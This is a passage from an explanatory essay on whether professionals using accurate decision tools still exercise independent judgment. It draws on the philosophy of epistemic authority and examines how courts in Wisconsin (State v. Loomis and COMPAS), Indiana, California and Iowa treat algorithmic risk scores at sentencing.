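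To recognize a "broken leg," a decisive fact that the tool did not take into account, the professional has to know what went into the recommendation. A judge who raises the risk estimate because of a long list of prior arrests counts those arrests twice if the score already includes them. Better tools also leave fewer overlooked facts to find. An actuarial score with ten inputs omits nearly everything about a person, while a language model may have processed every note in the file, and a system like Microsoft's can request facts that it lacks. The professional is then left to find mostly facts that never reached the file, along with errors in it.

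As the broken-leg case shows, the most useful way for a busy professional to check a recommendation is to look for relevant facts that were not included in the tool's data. This is quicker than working the whole case again, and it focuses on the cases in which an override would improve the decision. When the professional does rework the whole case, the tool's answer is usually the better one.

### Whether following a tool by policy can be judgment

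Philosophers disagree about whether someone who recognizes a better judge should still weigh the matter at all. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Raz argues that someone has legitimate authority over a person when that person would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by acting on their own assessment. On his account, the directive then replaces those reasons in the person's decision rather than being weighed alongside them.

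Raz's argument for replacement resembles the override arithmetic. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) quotes it at length. Suppose a man is wrong more often than an authority. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's view some extra weight where the two differ. He errs at the authority's rate when he ends up agreeing with it, and at his own, higher rate when he still disagrees. Raz concludes that he can do as well as the authority only by letting its judgment replace his own entirely.

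But Raz assumes that "there is no other relevant information available". The professional in the example has such information in 30 of the disagreements, so Raz's argument supports following the tool in the other 230 but does not settle what to do in those 30. Someone who accepts his argument could therefore still adopt the policy that is 91.8% accurate.

Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends the idea from action to belief. She holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons. She counts instruments such as thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a diagnostic program could presumably be one too. As Lackey recounts, Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5%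 of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

Professionals who override a good tool on hunches behave like the people in this experiment. The comparison does not hold in a broken-leg case, where the professional knows a decisive fact that the tool does not take into account, because the people watching the lights have no such information about the next flash.

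Lackey rejects replacement and says that expert opinion is always evidence to weigh with the rest, as a jury weighs an expert witness. She challenges Zagzebski with the example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski answers that the patient may stop treating the physician as an authority. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with other things they know, and Lackey points out that this is weighing. She adds that weighing need not worsen anyone's results, because a person could give the authority's view so much weight that it always outweighs their other evidence, and would then do exactly as well as the rats.

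Lackey goes further and claims that people would do better than the rats if they followed an authority except when its advice was "highly doubtful". Goldberg's clinicians are evidence against this as a general claim. They could follow the rule except when they doubted it, and all of them did worse than the rule. Lackey also proposes an exception for cases in which one knows that the authority is wrong. That exception cannot do harm, since nobody can know something false, but a person who is mistaken usually feels just as sure as a person who knows. A professional needs an exception based on more than confidence, such as a specific fact that the tool did not have.

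Some defenders of replacement allow exceptions. Hexsel replies to Lackey with a narrower version that lets a person rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), which discusses absurd expert claims, Thomas Grundmann lets lay people use reasons from outside the expert's field to decide whether the expert still deserves their trust. In practice, a physician following either view would often act as Lackey recommends, but a physician also has knowledge inside the field, so Lackey's description is more natural.

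The three positions differ on whether a professional who follows a tool by policy is exercising judgment. For Raz, the professional judges whether the tool meets the test for authority, then stops judging individual cases within its range. Zagzebski also relies on a prior judgment, made conscientiously, that beliefs taken from the authority will hold up better on reflection than one's own. Lackey objects that members of a closed group can pass this test because the group has shaped how they reflect. A hospital whose staff all learned their trade from the same program might have that problem, so the staff should check the program against patients' later outcomes as well as their own sense of what is right. On Lackey's view, the professional can give the tool enormous weight and still be judging each case, provided that the facts of the case could change the decision.

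Lackey's view fits the duty best, because independent judgment requires that one could have reached a different conclusion. A radiologist might test a program on 500 old scans with known results, find that it is more accurate than she is on one kind of fracture, and decide to follow it for those fractures unless she notices something it could not have seen. She uses independent judgment when she sets this policy, and a little more each time she checks a scan for an exception. If she stopped checking, she would be judging the program instead of the patient. The House of Lords made a similar distinction for officials' policies in *British Oxygen*.

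### What remains when the tool is nearly always right

Defenders of the duty have several replies that do not assume the professional is more accurate than the tool. Some hold however accurate the tool is, while others justify much less than requiring a fresh judgment in every case.

A tool may be extremely accurate about a narrower question than the one the professional has to decide. A risk score estimates the chance of reoffending, but preventing reoffending is only one purpose of a sentence. A correct diagnosis of a slow-growing cancer does not settle whether a frail patient of ninety should have surgery. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that opinions offered as expert often contain values from outside the expert's field. A program that recommends surgery may similarly have a built-in view about how to weigh length of life against comfort, and more accurate diagnosis would not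 make that view right for the patient. Raz's theory supports the same point, since he thinks an authority's directives should rest on the reasons that apply to the person who follows them.

This reply holds even if the tool is perfect, but it does not justify the professional in reconsidering the narrow question the tool answers. A judge who rightly says that a sentence depends on more than risk still has no reason to replace a good risk estimate with a worse one of the judge's own. Sometimes the tool's question is nearly the whole decision. When a physician only has to say whether a wrist is broken, there may be no wider question to consider.

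Some decisions also require a person who can answer for them. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who is off work when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reviews them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know it. But Lackey thinks Matilda can't properly assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer any questions about it. A physician who passes on a program's diagnosis without opening the file is in the same position, however accurate the program is.

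Matilda should have read the results, and she might well have reached the same diagnosis. The reply therefore supports examining the case but does not justify overriding the tool. If the tool is right 99% of the time and the professional 80%, a professional who insists on their own conclusion will get 190 more cases wrong in every 1,000, and few patients would accept that so that their doctor could exercise independent judgment. The reply is also weaker if the program can answer the patient's questions better than the physician can. That leaves legal accountability, which the law could assign to whoever chose the program.

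Courts have a stronger claim than radiologists to keep deciding for themselves when a tool is more accurate. Raz limits authority to matters on which acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Reading a scan clearly meets this condition, but it is much less clear that deciding whether to imprison someone does, because the defendant is owed a hearing however accurate the tool is. After hearing the defendant, a judge can give the tool's estimate great weight, but must still personally decide the question the hearing was held to settle.

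A more practical worry is that professionals who always follow a tool may lose the ability to notice when it fails, a risk that researchers have begun to study among clinicians. Lackey similarly argues that people who let an authority replace their other reasons stop gathering evidence and making connections of their own, so they have little to fall back on if they lose faith in the authority. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will need the skill again, for instance when a new disease appears or the system goes down. Such occasions are rarer with a very accurate tool, but they are just as serious.

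Still, professionals can keep up a skill without using it to decide every case. They could work through 50 cases in every 1,000 with the tool's answer hidden. At the accuracy rates in the main example, acting on their own answers in those cases would cause about five extra errors, and comparing their answers with the tool's before treating anyone would prevent most of them. The worry about losing skill therefore supports regular practice, but it is a poor reason to require everyone to make a fresh judgment every time.

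A program used in a thousand hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them, whereas one doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. Shared reliance on a tool also makes second opinions useless. If two professionals are each right 80% of the time and err independently, both are wrong in only 4% of cases. If both follow the same tool, and it is right 90% of the time, both are wrong in 10%. A tool that is right 99% of the time makes fewer errors, but they may all fall on patients with the same unusual anatomy.

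Such errors are also hard to discover once everyone defers to the tool. If physicians always adopt the program's diagnosis, the recorded diagnoses will match the program's whether it is improving or getting worse. To tell which, someone has to keep making decisions without the program or check its answers against later outcomes. Auditing a sample of cases can do this, but the sample has to be large enough to include the groups for which the tool might fail.

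Accuracy is therefore a good reason for routine deference when the tool answers the whole question, nobody has facts that it lacks, and no one is owed a human decision. Some prescription renewals may already meet these conditions. For these, a physician's signature on every file adds little safety, and a state with good evidence about the tool could reasonably let it decide openly while physicians review a sample. The later stages of Utah's acne pilot move in that direction. But as long as the rules require a physician to approve each prescription, a physician who signs without looking misleads the patient, however accurate the tool is.

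## Sentencing with a risk score under State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that judges may consider a risk score when choosing a sentence but must have other reasons for it. The trial judge had cited Loomis's score when he ruled out probation. The court upheld the sentence, largely because the judge said afterward that the score had made no difference.

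### The charges, the score and the sentence

Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013. They charged him with recklessly endangering safety, trying to flee a traffic officer, driving a car without its owner's consent and two firearms offenses. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to the fleeing and driving charges. Under the plea agreement, the other three charges were "read in", which meant the judge could consider them in sentencing him but could not punish him for them separately. He faced up to seventeen and a half years.

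Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which gives a US court background on a convicted person before sentencing. A corrections agent attached an assessment from COMPAS, a program Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The assessment also listed 21 questions and answers about his background, including twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

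The presentence report warned that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited Loomis's high scores. Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation "because of the seriousness of the crime" and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. The two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five years under supervision.

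Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was the wrong tool for deciding whether to send someone to prison and that judges did not know which state's offenders it compared a defendant with. Judge Horne denied the request. He said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned the score. He said he had based the sentence on the crime and Loomis's poor prospects on supervision, and that the score had reinforced his view.

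On appeal, Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program improperly used gender. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge and could have corrected any wrong answer in it. She wrote that a judge who weighs the score with other facts about a person is still sentencing that person individually. She accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women on average, so ignoring it would make the estimates less accurate.

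Her reply about accuracy is incomplete. Loomis could have shown that he had eleven arrests instead of twelve, but he had no way to show that the program gave arrests too much weight. The judge did correct a more ordinary mistake from the same sentencing hearing. *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), the State's brief, recounts that Judge Horne had held a person's death against Loomis, who had given that person pills. Both sides later agreed that Loomis's actions had no connection to the death, and the judge changed the sentence in that related case.

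### What a sentencing judge must do

Bradley listed three permitted uses of a COMPAS score. A judge may use it to find low-risk people who would otherwise go to prison and divert them to an alternative, or to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. It can also help the judge set the terms of that supervision, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring, and respond to violations.

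Bradley then limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised in the community. She explained that sentences have purposes, such as retribution and deterrence, that COMPAS does not address. A high risk of reoffending, for example, does not make the current crime more serious. Indiana's highest court had set similar limits in *Malenchik v. State* (2010).

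Under paragraph 99 of the opinion, the judge must also explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must state the limits and give the judge five written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
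- Some studies suggest that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

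These cautions reflected the evidence in 2016, and Bradley wrote that they should change as new evidence appeared.

The permitted uses and the limits are hard to apply together. If the realistic choice is between probation and prison, a judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised in the community has decided on prison. The opinion could be read to let a low score keep someone out of prison but not to let a high score put anyone in. That fits the first permitted use, but the second covers high scores too. Schimel and Remington proposed a looser reading, in which the score can be one reason among others for choosing prison but cannot decide the matter by itself. Bradley seems to have applied something like this to Loomis, since she asked only whether the score had been determinative. A cautious judge would follow the stricter wording and give a high score no role in choosing prison.

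### The freedom to disagree with a score

Wisconsin's corrections department predicts its staff will disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tools miss. Bradley quoted this figure and wrote that judges, too, should use their discretion with each defendant.

The 10% figure is a prediction, and the opinion does not report how often staff actually disagree or how often they are right when they do. But the figure offers a rough check on reviewers who never disagree. If each case had an independent 10% chance of producing a disagreement, a reviewer would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of going 50 cases without one (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005), so such a record would justify asking the reviewer some questions.

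The department's reason for disagreeing resembles Meehl's broken-leg test, and judges can easily misapply it. The department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence despite never having committed a violent offense. Schimel and Remington note that the violence scale already includes a person's history of violence, so a judge who lowered the estimate because this person has never been violent would be counting the same fact twice.

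In *State v. Samsa* (2014), an opinion by Presiding Judge Hoover, Wisconsin's appeals court had already upheld a judge who rejected a risk score. Jordan Samsa pleaded no contest to sexually assaulting a fourteen-year-old. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as low, and the corrections agent recommended probation with a year in jail. The judge gave him the maximum, five years in prison and five under supervision. He cited a separate part of the assessment, the needs scales, which listed housing, leisure and family criminality among Samsa's likely problems. Corrections staff use these scales to choose treatment and services. Samsa later filed a report warning that someone who read them without the risk score could misjudge his risk.

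Samsa argued that the judge could not use the needs scales to call him a high risk when COMPAS had rated him low. Hoover took this to mean that a judge's discretion must yield to the program, which he called untenable. Hoover was right that judges need authority to depart from a score, but the needs scales were a weak basis for doing so here. The sentencing judge had a better reason to distrust the low score, because the presentence report recommended specialized tools for sex offenders and nobody had used one. That justified ordering the right test, but it did not show that Samsa was dangerous. After *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge can reject a low score and cite a high one as support, and the appeals courts will probably defer in either case.

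### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result in *Loomis* but worried that readers might take it as permission to rely on COMPAS assessments. The lower court had asked whether due process prohibits judges from "relying on" them, as quoted in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015). The dictionary Roggensack consulted defined "rely" as to depend on something or place full confidence in it, and "consider" as to observe, contemplate or weigh it. She concluded that a judge may consider a score but would violate due process by relying on it.

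This distinction is clear enough in extreme cases, but Wisconsin courts already had a broader definition of reliance. In Loomis's first appeal brief, *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Rosenberg (2015) quoted an earlier ruling on inaccurate information at sentencing, under which a judge relies on information by giving it explicit attention, so that it forms part of the basis for the sentence. Judge Horne did that when he listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. Schimel and Remington conceded that Horne "did rely on COMPAS", and according to Rosenberg's second *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015), the Court of Appeals thought so too. But Roggensack wrote that Horne had only mentioned the score in passing.

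Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined Bradley's opinion but would also have required any judge who considers a risk tool to evaluate on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence. She admitted that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

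Her rule would give appeals courts more to check, because a judge cannot explain why a score matters for a defendant without knowing what it measures. But the tool's general strengths and weaknesses are the same in every case, so judges might soon read out a standard paragraph about them. They would also struggle to evaluate a tool that the state's highest court could not understand even with two sets of lawyers to help. Some might have to say they could not tell how much the score was worth, which would be a good reason to give it little weight.

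### Testing "the same sentence"

When Judge Horne sentenced Loomis in August 2013, he knew from the presentence report that risk scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not write its five cautions until three years later. Bradley reasoned that the cautions exist partly to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, and that Horne had given this one "little or no weight". Horne had said so himself, and she found the sentencing transcript consistent with his account.

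The same court had been more skeptical in *State v. Travis* (2013), in which a judge sentenced a man under the mistaken belief that a mandatory minimum applied. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence anyway. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Wisconsin supreme court sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013), the justices discounted that statement and looked at what he had said at sentencing. In deciding whether he had relied on the mistake, they also considered it irrelevant that other information might have justified the sentence.

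The two cases differ legally. Under the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Larry A. Tiepelman* (2006), a defendant must show that the judge actually relied on inaccurate information, and the State must then prove that the error was harmless. Travis could show that the judge was wrong about the minimum sentence. Loomis could not show that his score was wrong, partly because the formula was secret. The secrecy he complained about therefore helped keep the burden from shifting to the State.

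The standard in *Loomis* would rarely lead to reversal unless the judge gave no reason except the score or admitted that the score had decided the matter. A judge who simply followed the score could nearly always find other factors to support the sentence. The judge can always cite the seriousness of the crime, and most defendants with high scores also have long records, because COMPAS draws mainly on criminal history. The standard also penalizes candor, since a judge risks reversal by admitting that the score was decisive, but not by failing to mention or notice it.

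Some of Judge Horne's reasons for the sentence were not independent of the COMPAS score. The seriousness of the crime was separate from the risk of reoffending, but Loomis's arrests and failures on supervision were among the answers in his COMPAS assessment. The judge found that the score agreed with Loomis's record, but the score was partly based on that record.

A score that only corroborates a decision can still have influence. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending on probation, and rules out probation whenever the chance is above 50%. Suppose the score contains new information, and that people who reoffend are twice as likely to score high as people who don't, and half as likely to score low. A high score would then raise the judge's estimate to 75%, and a low score would reduce it to 43%. If the score is high, the judge can truthfully say that the sentence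 would have been the same without it, even though a low score would have led to probation.

Judge Horne said what he would have done without a score, but not what he would have done with a low one. If a low score would not have changed his mind, the high one had no effect on the sentence and he did not need to cite it. Otherwise, COMPAS had a real influence on whether Loomis went to prison, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the limits. Rosenberg also quotes him as saying that judges "consistently get training" to use COMPAS in choosing between prison and community supervision, which makes it harder to believe that he gave the score almost no weight.

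The judge in *Loomis* may also have been sincere but mistaken. He gave his explanation seventeen months after the sentencing, and he had never considered the case without the score in front of him. The trial judge in *Anderson* had at least recorded his essential findings before he saw a lawyer's draft. A sentencing judge could similarly write down a provisional sentence before reading the COMPAS pages. If the final sentence matched it, an appeals court would have better evidence than the judge's memory.

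### The best defense of the ruling

Judges must estimate the risk of reoffending with or without a score, because protecting the public is one of the purposes of sentencing. If the court had banned scores, judges would have had to rely more on intuition. Bradley quoted the court's earlier warning about conclusions that seem "intuitively correct at the moment", and research since Meehl suggests that the warning is sound.

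The evidence for COMPAS was modest. Schimel and Remington reported accuracy figures of 0.66 to 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A figure of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen person who reoffended will have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 70% of the time. Bradley described a 2007 California study that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study in the state found that the general scale met the usual standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. An imperfect tool may still predict better than a judge's hunch, so the court had reason to allow it as one factor.

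Loomis also made it easy for the court to uphold his sentence. His lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Loomis was asking the court to hold that judges may never consider the score. Schimel and Remington recount that Judge Horne also discussed Loomis's chaotic upbringing, his girlfriend's view of him as a good father, his patchy work history, his need for drug treatment and the risk that the shooting could have killed someone.

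Judge Horne therefore probably exercised independent judgment. The ruling's weakness is that a judge who simply adopted the score and then recited the defendant's record could pass the same test.

### Whether the warnings change decisions

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* argues that the written cautions are unlikely to make judges more skeptical. The caution about race, for example, mentions that studies have raised questions but not how serious the questions are. The news organization ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only the caution cannot tell whether to give a score slightly less weight or ignore it.

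The *Harvard Law Review* comment adds that judges cannot inspect the formula and are under pressure to use such tools, which many officials and scholars endorse. Judges are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen even if it is poor evidence, and a warning does not make them forget the figure.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants saw fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who reoffended. Plainer language and information about the program's low accuracy made essentially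 no difference.

The researchers then added strong graphic warnings, feedback and rewards for correct answers. Participants followed the advice less, but they became more likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth. This suggests that warnings can make people distrust a tool without helping them tell when it is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that risk scores influence decisions less than critics fear. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that a program's advice had only a small effect on lay participants' predictions in bail cases. Judges choosing sentences may behave differently. An experienced judge might make better use of a warning about a score, but judges also get poor feedback, since they cannot see whether a person they imprisoned would have reoffended on probation. If scores have little effect on judges too, the warnings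 have less harm to prevent, but accurate scores also do less good.

A better advisement would state how many of every 100 people in Wisconsin with a given score reoffended, and which facts the score already counts. The *Harvard Law Review* comment prefers stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose methods are secret. But as Schimel and Remington point out, researchers can test a tool without its formula by following people over time and comparing their scores with whether they reoffended. Such a study would show how far judges can trust the tool in general, but not which defendants' scores are wrong.

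### Two sentencing statements

Suppose a judge has to sentence a burglar, Mr. Reed, whom COMPAS rates as a high risk. This statement only appears to satisfy paragraph 99:

> I have read the presentence report, including the COMPAS assessment, and I am aware of its limitations. The score is only one factor and does not determine my decision. Probation is not appropriate given the seriousness of the offense, the defendant's criminal history and the need to protect the public. The assessment supports that conclusion, but I would impose the same sentence without it. I sentence the defendant to two years in prison.

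The following one satisfies it:

> Mr. Reed broke into a house while a family slept upstairs. He was already on probation for another burglary and had missed nine of his last twelve appointments. His lawyer asks for probation because he has found a warehouse job. If he had been keeping his appointments, I would have agreed and ordered a curfew. As it is, I do not believe an agent could supervise him, so I sentence him to two years in prison. COMPAS rates him a high risk, but it counts the same arrests and failures on probation, so I have given it no weight in choosing prison or the length of the sentence. I will use it to decide how often he must report after his release.

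One way to check such a statement is to cross out every mention of the score and see whether the remaining reasons still lead to the sentence. In the second statement, the remaining reasons do. The first lists the seriousness of the offense and Mr. Reed's history but gives no facts about either, and the judge could read it aloud unchanged at almost any sentencing. An appeals court might accept it anyway, although Wisconsin law requires judges to explain, using the relevant facts, how a sentence serves its purposes.

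The second judge also says what would have led to probation, which paragraph 99 does not require. If the agency's records show that Mr. Reed missed only two appointments, his lawyer can therefore ask the judge to reconsider. The first statement gives the lawyer no such basis. But a judge who had already adopted the score could still write the second statement afterward, so it would be more convincing alongside a provisional sentence written before the judge saw the score.

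## Sentencing rules since Loomis and what judges do with risk scores

Wisconsin lets judges consider a risk score as long as they have other reasons for the sentence. Indiana and California do not let judges use scores to set the length of a sentence, at least formally, while Iowa requires judges to consider one when they decide how long some people must stay in prison before parole. How judges use scores also depends on who gets blamed for a mistake, since a judge who releases someone despite a high score may be held responsible if that person commits another crime.

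### Indiana's line between length and manner

Anthony Malenchik, aged twenty, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. A probation officer had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers a person's criminal record, work, family, friends, attitudes and use of free time. He scored 41, in the high-risk category. The judge mentioned the score twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

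In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld a sentence because the trial judge had ample grounds for it apart from the risk score. Justice Dickson, writing for the court, held that a score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, meaning a fact that justifies a harsher or milder sentence, and that it should not determine the sentence's total length. But judges may, and if possible should, use a score to decide how someone serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it, what treatment to order and how to design probation.

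Dickson relied partly on a warning in the LSI-R manual that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". He also noted that the probation officer who completes the tool must make subjective ratings, such as whether an aspect of someone's life has "some room for improvement", and that a judge who hears the evidence might rate the same things differently. A judge who adopts the score therefore also adopts the officer's opinions, which are no longer recognizable as opinions in the score.

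Under the *Malenchik* rule, a low score is not a mitigating factor either. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) describes a man convicted of child molesting who complained that his judge had not treated his relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating. The court took up his case alongside Malenchik's. But Dickson also wrote that a defendant may cite a favorable assessment when asking for a suspended sentence, which could keep that person out of prison altogether.

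Indiana's distinction is therefore less strict than it sounds. A judge could not use Malenchik's score to raise his sentence from six years to seven, but could use it to decide how many of the six he would spend in prison. The rule still gives defendants some protection, because the judge must justify the full six years by the crime and the defendant's record before considering the score. Not every state has offered that protection. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, recounts that Maine's highest court treated a high score as an aggravating factor in *State v. Gauthier*, in which a young man with a history of mental illness received sixty years for murder.

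Dickson was less careful about double counting. He did not object to a score that reflects facts already in evidence, because sentencing evidence often overlaps. But Malenchik's judge, like Loomis's, cited the high score alongside the criminal history it partly reflects, and a judge who sees only a score of 41 cannot tell how much of it came from that history.

### California's explanation of "high risk"

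*Standard 4.35. Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025), in the California Rules of Court, adopts much of *Loomis*, including its ban on using scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Under the standard, a score should not replace "the sound independent judgment of the court". A judge may consider it when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or whether a person normally ineligible for probation has shown grounds for an exception. The accompanying comment allows a judge to choose a sentence the score does not support if the circumstances justify it.

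The comment also suggests an order of decisions that makes the *Loomis* limits easier to follow. The judge would first decide whether to grant probation, with the score as one factor. If the judge refuses probation, he or she would then set the prison term without using the score. Refusing probation often means choosing prison, so this order doesn't remove that difficulty, but it makes clear when the judge should put the score aside.

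California addresses the difficulty mainly by explaining what the labels mean. People with medium and high scores may benefit most from supervision, so a high score does not necessarily make someone unsuitable for it. "High risk" also need not mean dangerous, since someone with a drug conviction may be very likely to use drugs again but quite unlikely to hurt anyone. The comment warns that a report that merely calls a defendant "high risk" may wrongly imply that the person must go to prison. Judges can use these explanations in their reasoning, which is mostly not true of the Wisconsin cautions.

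However, the standard leaves a gap because it calls for judges to consider a tool's limitations, such as bias or a lack of local testing, only if the probation report or a lawyer has raised them.

### How Iowa came to require scores

In an Iowa case, a judge relied on a risk score that came with no explanation. Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his ex-girlfriend's apartment door. Prosecutors recommended probation. The presentence report included one sentence about the Iowa Risk Revised, a risk assessment tool, which indicated that Guise "should be supervised at an intensive level". The judge told him that his risk level called for intensive supervision and that "for that reason" she was not accepting the plea agreement. She sentenced him to up to ten years in prison.

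Iowa's corrections staff use the tool to decide how closely to supervise someone in the community. In explaining her sentence, the judge treated advice to supervise Guise closely as a reason not to put him on probation. He had missed a probation appointment, violated a no-contact order and resisted arrest while awaiting sentence, which were better reasons to deny probation.

Iowa's intermediate appeals court threw out Guise's sentence because no statute authorized judges to use the risk assessment tool. In *State of Iowa v. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence because Guise had not made that argument. He had argued that the score violated due process, but only on appeal, after telling the sentencing judge that she could rely on the report. The court reached the same result that day in *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018), and also in a third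 case. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) quotes the law professor Doug Berman, who wrote that the court "dodges" the constitutional question.

Justice Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late but wrote separately to warn judges about unexplained scores. He compared them with the FBI's "bullet match" testimony, in which experts told juries for over a decade that bullets matched without explaining how many other bullets would have matched too. Appel also asked whether the Iowa tool counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Iowa judges may not be allowed to consider such arrests at sentencing, so a judge who used the score could be relying on them without knowing it. Checking the rest of the file would not reveal this, so the judge would have to know the tool's inputs.

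In 2019 the court approved the tools in more general terms. It held in *State v. Headley* that risk assessments are "pertinent information" for sentencing and that recommendations in a presentence report do not bind the judge, according to *State of Iowa v. Randy Wayne Camden*. That year the legislature went further for people convicted of robbery. The Iowa Code's *Parole or work release eligibility determination* requires judges sentencing people for certain offenses to decide when the defendant can first seek parole, based on all pertinent information, including "a validated risk assessment".

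The rule in Iowa is nearly the reverse of the one in *Loomis*, as Demetrias Martin's case shows. He had a 25-year sentence for robbery, and the judge had to set his minimum term at 50% to 70% of it, or 12.5 to 17.5 years. The presentence report rated him a high risk for violence but did not explain how the tool had reached that rating. His lawyer objected that he could not respond to a bare conclusion.

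Judge Tamra Roberts said she had to consider the score but would give it minimal weight "since I don't know what factors it relied on". She set the minimum at 70%, mainly because of the harm to the victim and the community. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld her decision in *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Martin* (2024). Justice McDermott wrote that a judge may consider a score unless the defendant presents evidence of "some actual unsoundness in it". Martin's lawyer had received the report two months before the hearing and could have called its author to testify.

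Roberts responded sensibly to a law that made her consider a number she could not evaluate. The higher court's demand is harder to defend. A lawyer with two months could have done more than object, but the report's author might know only which boxes to tick, and many defendants cannot afford an expert to test the tool. McDermott also did not decide what the State must show to establish that a tool is "validated", because Martin had not raised the point in time. The legislature made validation a condition, but it may be that nobody has to prove it unless the defense objects.

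In Iowa, an appeals court can now undo a sentence because the judge left out a risk score. Ryan Allen was sentenced to up to ten years, with a minimum of 65% of that term, after he broke into a Dairy Queen and threatened an employee. An appeals court sent the case back because the judge had not used a validated risk assessment. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), Sheets argued that his judge had not realized he could consider the risk information in the presentence report. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld his convictions but vacated his sentences, which suggests that it accepted this argument.

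| State | Can a score affect whether someone goes to prison? | Can it affect the length of the term? |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Yes, when the judge decides whether to suspend the sentence | Not the total, but it can affect how much the judge suspends |
| Wisconsin | Only as one factor in whether supervision would be safe | No |
| California | Only as one factor in whether supervision would be suitable | No |
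| Iowa | Yes, as pertinent information | Yes, and judges must consider it when setting some minimum terms |

Despite these differences, all four states leave the final decision to the judge and rely largely on the defense to find problems with a score. In the Iowa Court of Appeals' *State of Iowa v. Joseph Steven Tyler Harris* (2025), another challenge to a risk assessment failed because the defendant had not objected in time. A judge who wants to exercise independent judgment therefore cannot take a lawyer's silence as a sign that the score is sound.

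### Following, discounting and rejecting a score

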